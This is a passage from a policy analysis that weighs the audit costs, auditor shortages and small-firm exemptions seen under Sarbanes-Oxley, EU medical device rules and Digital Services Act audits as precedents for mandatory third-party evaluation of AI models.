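After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Under section 404(a), managers of listed companies must assess their internal controls, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to test the controls and report on the managers' assessment.

In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that smaller companies had faced disproportionately high audit costs. Among companies that had implemented section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, those worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, according to Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*. The median for those worth more than $1 billion was 13 cents, about a ninth as much. A developer with €20 million in revenue would pay an even larger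 share, €1.80 per €100, to have one release evaluated at the €360,000 estimated earlier.

Congress and the SEC responded with exemptions. The SEC repeatedly postponed the auditor's attestation requirement for companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010. Congress also exempted young listed companies in 2012, and the SEC exempted companies with low revenue in 2020. The table shows the thresholds as of June 2025, from GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025).

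| Type of company | Publicly held shares | Annual revenue | Outside attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | Under $75 million | Any | Exempt |
| Low revenue | $75 million to under $700 million | Under $100 million | Exempt |
| Medium-sized | $75 million to under $700 million | $100 million or more | Required |
| Large | $700 million or more | Any | Required |
| Emerging growth, for up to five years | Other conditions apply | Under $1.235 billion | Exempt |

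The low-revenue exemption was meant for firms such as biotechnology companies, which spend years developing a product before they sell anything. Many AI start-ups are likewise worth a lot but sell little.

GAO followed 98 companies as they lost their exemption and found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, that year. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies paid for a rehearsal, and they rose by another $47,000 the year after. These figures are approximate because the companies were not a representative sample and auditors don't bill the attestation separately. One biotechnology company expected its audit fees to rise from $500,000 to $1 million, with a further $400,000 in internal costs.

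The evidence on accuracy is less clear. A company has to restate its published accounts when it finds a serious error in them. SEC figures reproduced by GAO show that from 2014 to 2016, an average of 2.5 percent of small exempt companies made a material restatement each year, compared with 2.7 percent of the medium-sized companies that needed an attestation. That comparison shows no visible harm from the exemption. But 4 percent of emerging growth companies, which were also exempt, restated their accounts. These companies are also younger, which may explain some of the difference.

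GAO also examined 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023. Of the 56 exempt companies, 41 (73 percent) reported both ineffective controls and a material weakness, compared with 26 of the 44 others (59 percent). The 14-point difference could be due to chance, because the sample is small and the 95 percent interval runs from about −4 to 33 points. The sample also includes only companies that found an error. If nobody outside a company tests its controls, some errors may never be found, so a low restatement rate can reflect weak checking.

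Two peer-reviewed studies looked at costs and benefits together. Iliev (2010), in *The Journal of Finance*, used the $75 million threshold as a natural experiment and found that section 404 made reported earnings more cautious but reduced the market value of small companies overall. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*, found evidence against the exemption. They estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. They compared this saving with $719 million in lower earnings at companies that left their control problems unrepaired, and a $935 million fall in market value that was delayed while the problems stayed hidden. Iliev studied the first years of the law, when compliance was most expensive, so both studies may be right about their own period.

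Even full attestations miss many problems. In a study GAO reviewed, Radu and Segalin Zanella (2023) found that among companies that later restated their accounts, auditors had warned about the controls at 34 percent and approved them at the other 66 percent.

AI developers can expect the same pattern, with costs that burden small firms most and jump when a firm crosses the threshold. The work may also grow even if the rules don't change. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, although the audit standard dates from 2007.

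Audit methods are harder to transfer to AI. An accountant checks a fixed set of books against settled rules, but an AI evaluator often has to decide what to measure. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay by Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent checks of AI, argues that AI evaluators can borrow the older professions' institutions, such as accreditation and independence rules, but few of their techniques.

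### Medical devices

The EU tightened its rules on medical devices in 2017. All but the simplest devices need a certificate from an officially designated notified body, and these bodies had to qualify again under the new rules. When the regulation took effect in May 2021, a year later than planned, authorities had designated only about 20 bodies, compared with more than 50 under the old rules.

The number then grew to 39 by July 2023, 51 by November 2024 and 53 by early 2026. The last count comes from a survey by the Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026) and includes bodies that certify only laboratory tests. Getting back to roughly the old number therefore took nearly nine years from the law's adoption, and many of the designated bodies had done similar work before.

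Meanwhile, manufacturers had to wait for assessments. Citeline's *Latest Numbers Show How MDR And IVDR Certificates Are Growing* reports that notified bodies had long been under pressure to do more assessments than their resources allowed. *Survey Results from Team Notified Body on the MDR and IVDR* reports that by the end of 2025, members of the notified bodies' European association had received 25,978 applications under the device regulation and issued 17,260 certificates. The difference is about 8,700, though some of those applications must have failed.

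The bodies weren't working through the queue any faster by then. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates issued* gives cumulative totals of 5,727, 11,292 and 16,453 certificates at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025, so the bodies issued 5,565 new certificates in 2024 and 5,161 in 2025. At the 2025 rate, a backlog of 8,700 would take about 20 months to clear, even if nobody else applied.

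An assessment is slow even after a manufacturer has signed a contract with a notified body. In a Commission survey published in August 2025, 60 percent of the bodies said that checking a manufacturer's quality system together with a product took 13 to 18 months, and another 29 percent said 19 to 24 months. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* adds that the file spends an average of 58 percent of that time with the manufacturer. In a 15-month assessment, the notified body would have the file for only about six months. More evaluators would shorten the wait for a contract, but manufacturers would still have to answer the evaluators' questions themselves.

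Incomplete applications accounted for 39 percent of refusals. In another 26 percent, the manufacturer had applied to a body not designated for that kind of device. If a state designated AI evaluators by type of risk, a small developer could make the same mistake unless the state published a clear list of what each evaluator could test.

In March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines. Devices certified under the old rules could stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk, if the manufacturer applied for a new certificate by May 2024 and signed a contract with a notified body by that September. This prevented a mass withdrawal of working products. But a start-up with its first device had no old certificate to extend, so it had to wait in the queue while established competitors kept selling.

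An EY study for the European Commission, cited by RAPS, found that more than half of the EU's medical device companies had cut their product portfolios to cope with the rules. A large manufacturer can drop a marginal product and rely on the rest, but a firm with only one product can't. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simpler rules that would replace the fixed five-year life of certificates with periodic reviews.

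The shortage is a warning for AI policy because the EU made certificates compulsory before it had enough people to issue them. The Code lets a developer go ahead if it has searched for an evaluator without success. This protects small developers from an endless wait, but it also means that a shortage of evaluators leads to untested models rather than delayed ones.

A device may stay on the market for a decade with few changes, so its maker can spread the cost of a certificate over many years of sales. But a language model that waited 15 months for an evaluation would probably be obsolete before its release.

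### Online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a yearly independent audit of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU. The auditor checks whether the company follows the act, including its duty to assess "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children. This is the closest precedent for AI evaluation because nobody had carried out such audits before.

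All 19 services in the first round found auditors and published audit reports in late 2024, and three large accountancy firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a small specialist. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) notes that many of the accountancy firms already had business relationships with the platforms.

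*From regulation to reality*, an article in KPMG's own magazine, Compact, counts 18 of the 19 reports as negative because the auditors found at least some breaches or could not confirm compliance. But on the central duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, Albert found mostly positive conclusions, with a negative one only for X.

Outside reviewers thought the audits were shallow. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that EY had copied the wording of the law as its test criteria for Facebook and left the company to define unclear terms. For example, Facebook must suspend people who "frequently" post obviously illegal content. The company had set the threshold at seven violations in a year, and EY didn't say whether that was reasonable. EY also gave no conclusion on 14 provisions because the Commission was investigating them, and it declined to give an opinion on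 how the algorithms worked.

AI evaluators face a similar temptation. Rumman Chowdhury of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence told Fathom that she helps clients define good performance in every project because no clear standards exist. This can make a test fit the product better, but a client that helps write the criteria can also make them easier to meet.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) compares the audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on three duties that involve algorithms. TikTok's auditors admitted that they couldn't check every change to its recommendation system over the year, and they gave a negative conclusion. YouTube's auditors gave a positive conclusion, saying they had confirmed that the company could tell children from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but they included no figures. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram accepted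 the age that users had typed in. Solarova and colleagues could read only the public versions of the reports, so the auditors may have done more than they disclosed. But if auditors who admit what they couldn't check give their clients worse results, platforms have a reason to hire less candid ones.

X seems to have acted on that incentive. FTI had criticised how X assessed its risks, and X refused to carry out its recommendations. For the second round, X hired BDO, which withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating. FTI's audit was not strict on every point. Zornetta points out that it found X compliant with the rule on giving researchers access to public data, although the Commission had accused X of breaking that rule.

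No audit fee from either round appears to be public. The closest evidence on small organisations comes from the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, since every other organisation in the first round was a large company. Le Taurillon's *Wikipedia and the Digital Services Act* reports that the foundation thinks complying with the whole act probably takes up a larger share of its resources than of any other very large platform's resources.

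In platform audits, as in AI evaluations, the client pays, the system keeps changing and the methods are new. Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors create simulated users and record what the algorithm shows them. AI evaluators already work this way when they question a model directly, so they start with better techniques than the first platform auditors used. The audits can't show whether a small firm could afford one, because the act covers only the largest platforms.

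### Whether a mandate brings forth evaluators

In all three industries, someone eventually did the audits, and how quickly they appeared depended mainly on whether they needed official approval first. Authorities must inspect a notified body before it can issue certificates, and the number of these bodies recovered slowly. Platform auditors need no advance licence, and every platform in the first round found one within about a year. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts 23 services in the second round. Two others, Temu and XNXX, had published no report by December 2025.

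Anyone can offer to evaluate a model under the EU's Code, as long as the developer can show that the evaluator is qualified. Soder and Oueslati are therefore probably right that evaluators would come forward. But the first may be large firms that know auditing better than they know biology or hacking, and a start-up without a safety team would struggle to tell which evaluators have the right expertise. California's designation of evaluators should filter out more of the weak ones, but it could create a queue like the one for medical devices.

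The precedents give less reason to hope that prices will fall. According to GAO, the cost of the attestation fell for companies of all sizes in the decade after 2004. But the regulator removed unnecessary procedures from the audit standard in 2007, so competition was not the only cause and may not have been the main one. Fees levelled off after a company's first year under the duty but didn't drop back.

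Small companies benefited from having a choice of auditor. After section 404 took effect, many of them moved from the largest audit firms to medium-sized and smaller ones, according to IAS Plus' *US GAO report on SOx impact on small public companies* (2006). They could do so because smaller audit firms already existed and followed the same standards as the large ones. Small AI developers have no comparable group of smaller evaluators to turn to. Spending public money on training new evaluators in universities and small firms might help these developers more than adding to the income of the few established evaluators.

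### Whether exempting small firms is cheap in safety

The accounting evidence is mixed. Small companies exempt from attestation restated their accounts about as often as medium-sized companies that paid for it, which suggests that the exemption did little harm. But Ge and colleagues' estimates suggest that the exemption cost investors and the companies several times what it saved.

The SEC also changed its position. In 2011, its staff studied companies with $75 million to $250 million in public shares and found no specific evidence that the savings from an exemption would justify the loss of investor protection, as Claims Journal's *Mid-size Companies Should Comply with Sarbanes-Oxley* (2011) reports. In 2020, the SEC exempted companies in that range with less than $100 million in revenue. Exemptions tend to grow because firms know they will save money and lobby for them, while the investors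 who might lose money don't yet know it.

Whichever reading is right, public shareholders in a company with $75 million in publicly held shares can lose at most $75 million on them, however bad the accounts are. Exempting companies below a certain size therefore limits the harm any one of them can cause. A size exemption for AI developers wouldn't limit harm this way, because the damage a model can do doesn't depend on its developer's revenue.

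Investors can also protect themselves by paying less for an exempt company's shares, since they know that no auditor has tested its controls. GAO cites several studies in which emerging growth companies sold their shares at a larger discount when they first listed. A company that finds the discount too high can voluntarily buy an attestation and say so in its annual report. People whom a dangerous model might harm can't respond by paying less, so an exempt AI developer feels no such pressure.

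Device law has no general exemption for small manufacturers, because a faulty pacemaker is as dangerous from a firm of 20 people as from a large one. How strictly a device is checked depends on its risk. The EU's AI Act follows similar reasoning when it sets its threshold by the computing used in training. Under this approach, small manufacturers face the full cost and delay, and patients are worse off when a useful product disappears.

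Smaller online platforms must publish reports on how they moderate content, but no auditor checks them. Zornetta found that auditors had identified material inaccuracies in the reports of nearly all the very large platforms. She infers that unaudited platforms almost certainly do worse, because they have fewer resources and attract less scrutiny. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it, because the audits that would provide the evidence don't take place. A regulator that exempted small AI developers could still collect such evidence by paying for evaluations of a few of them each year, chosen at random. Five evaluations at €360,000 each would cost €1.8 million.
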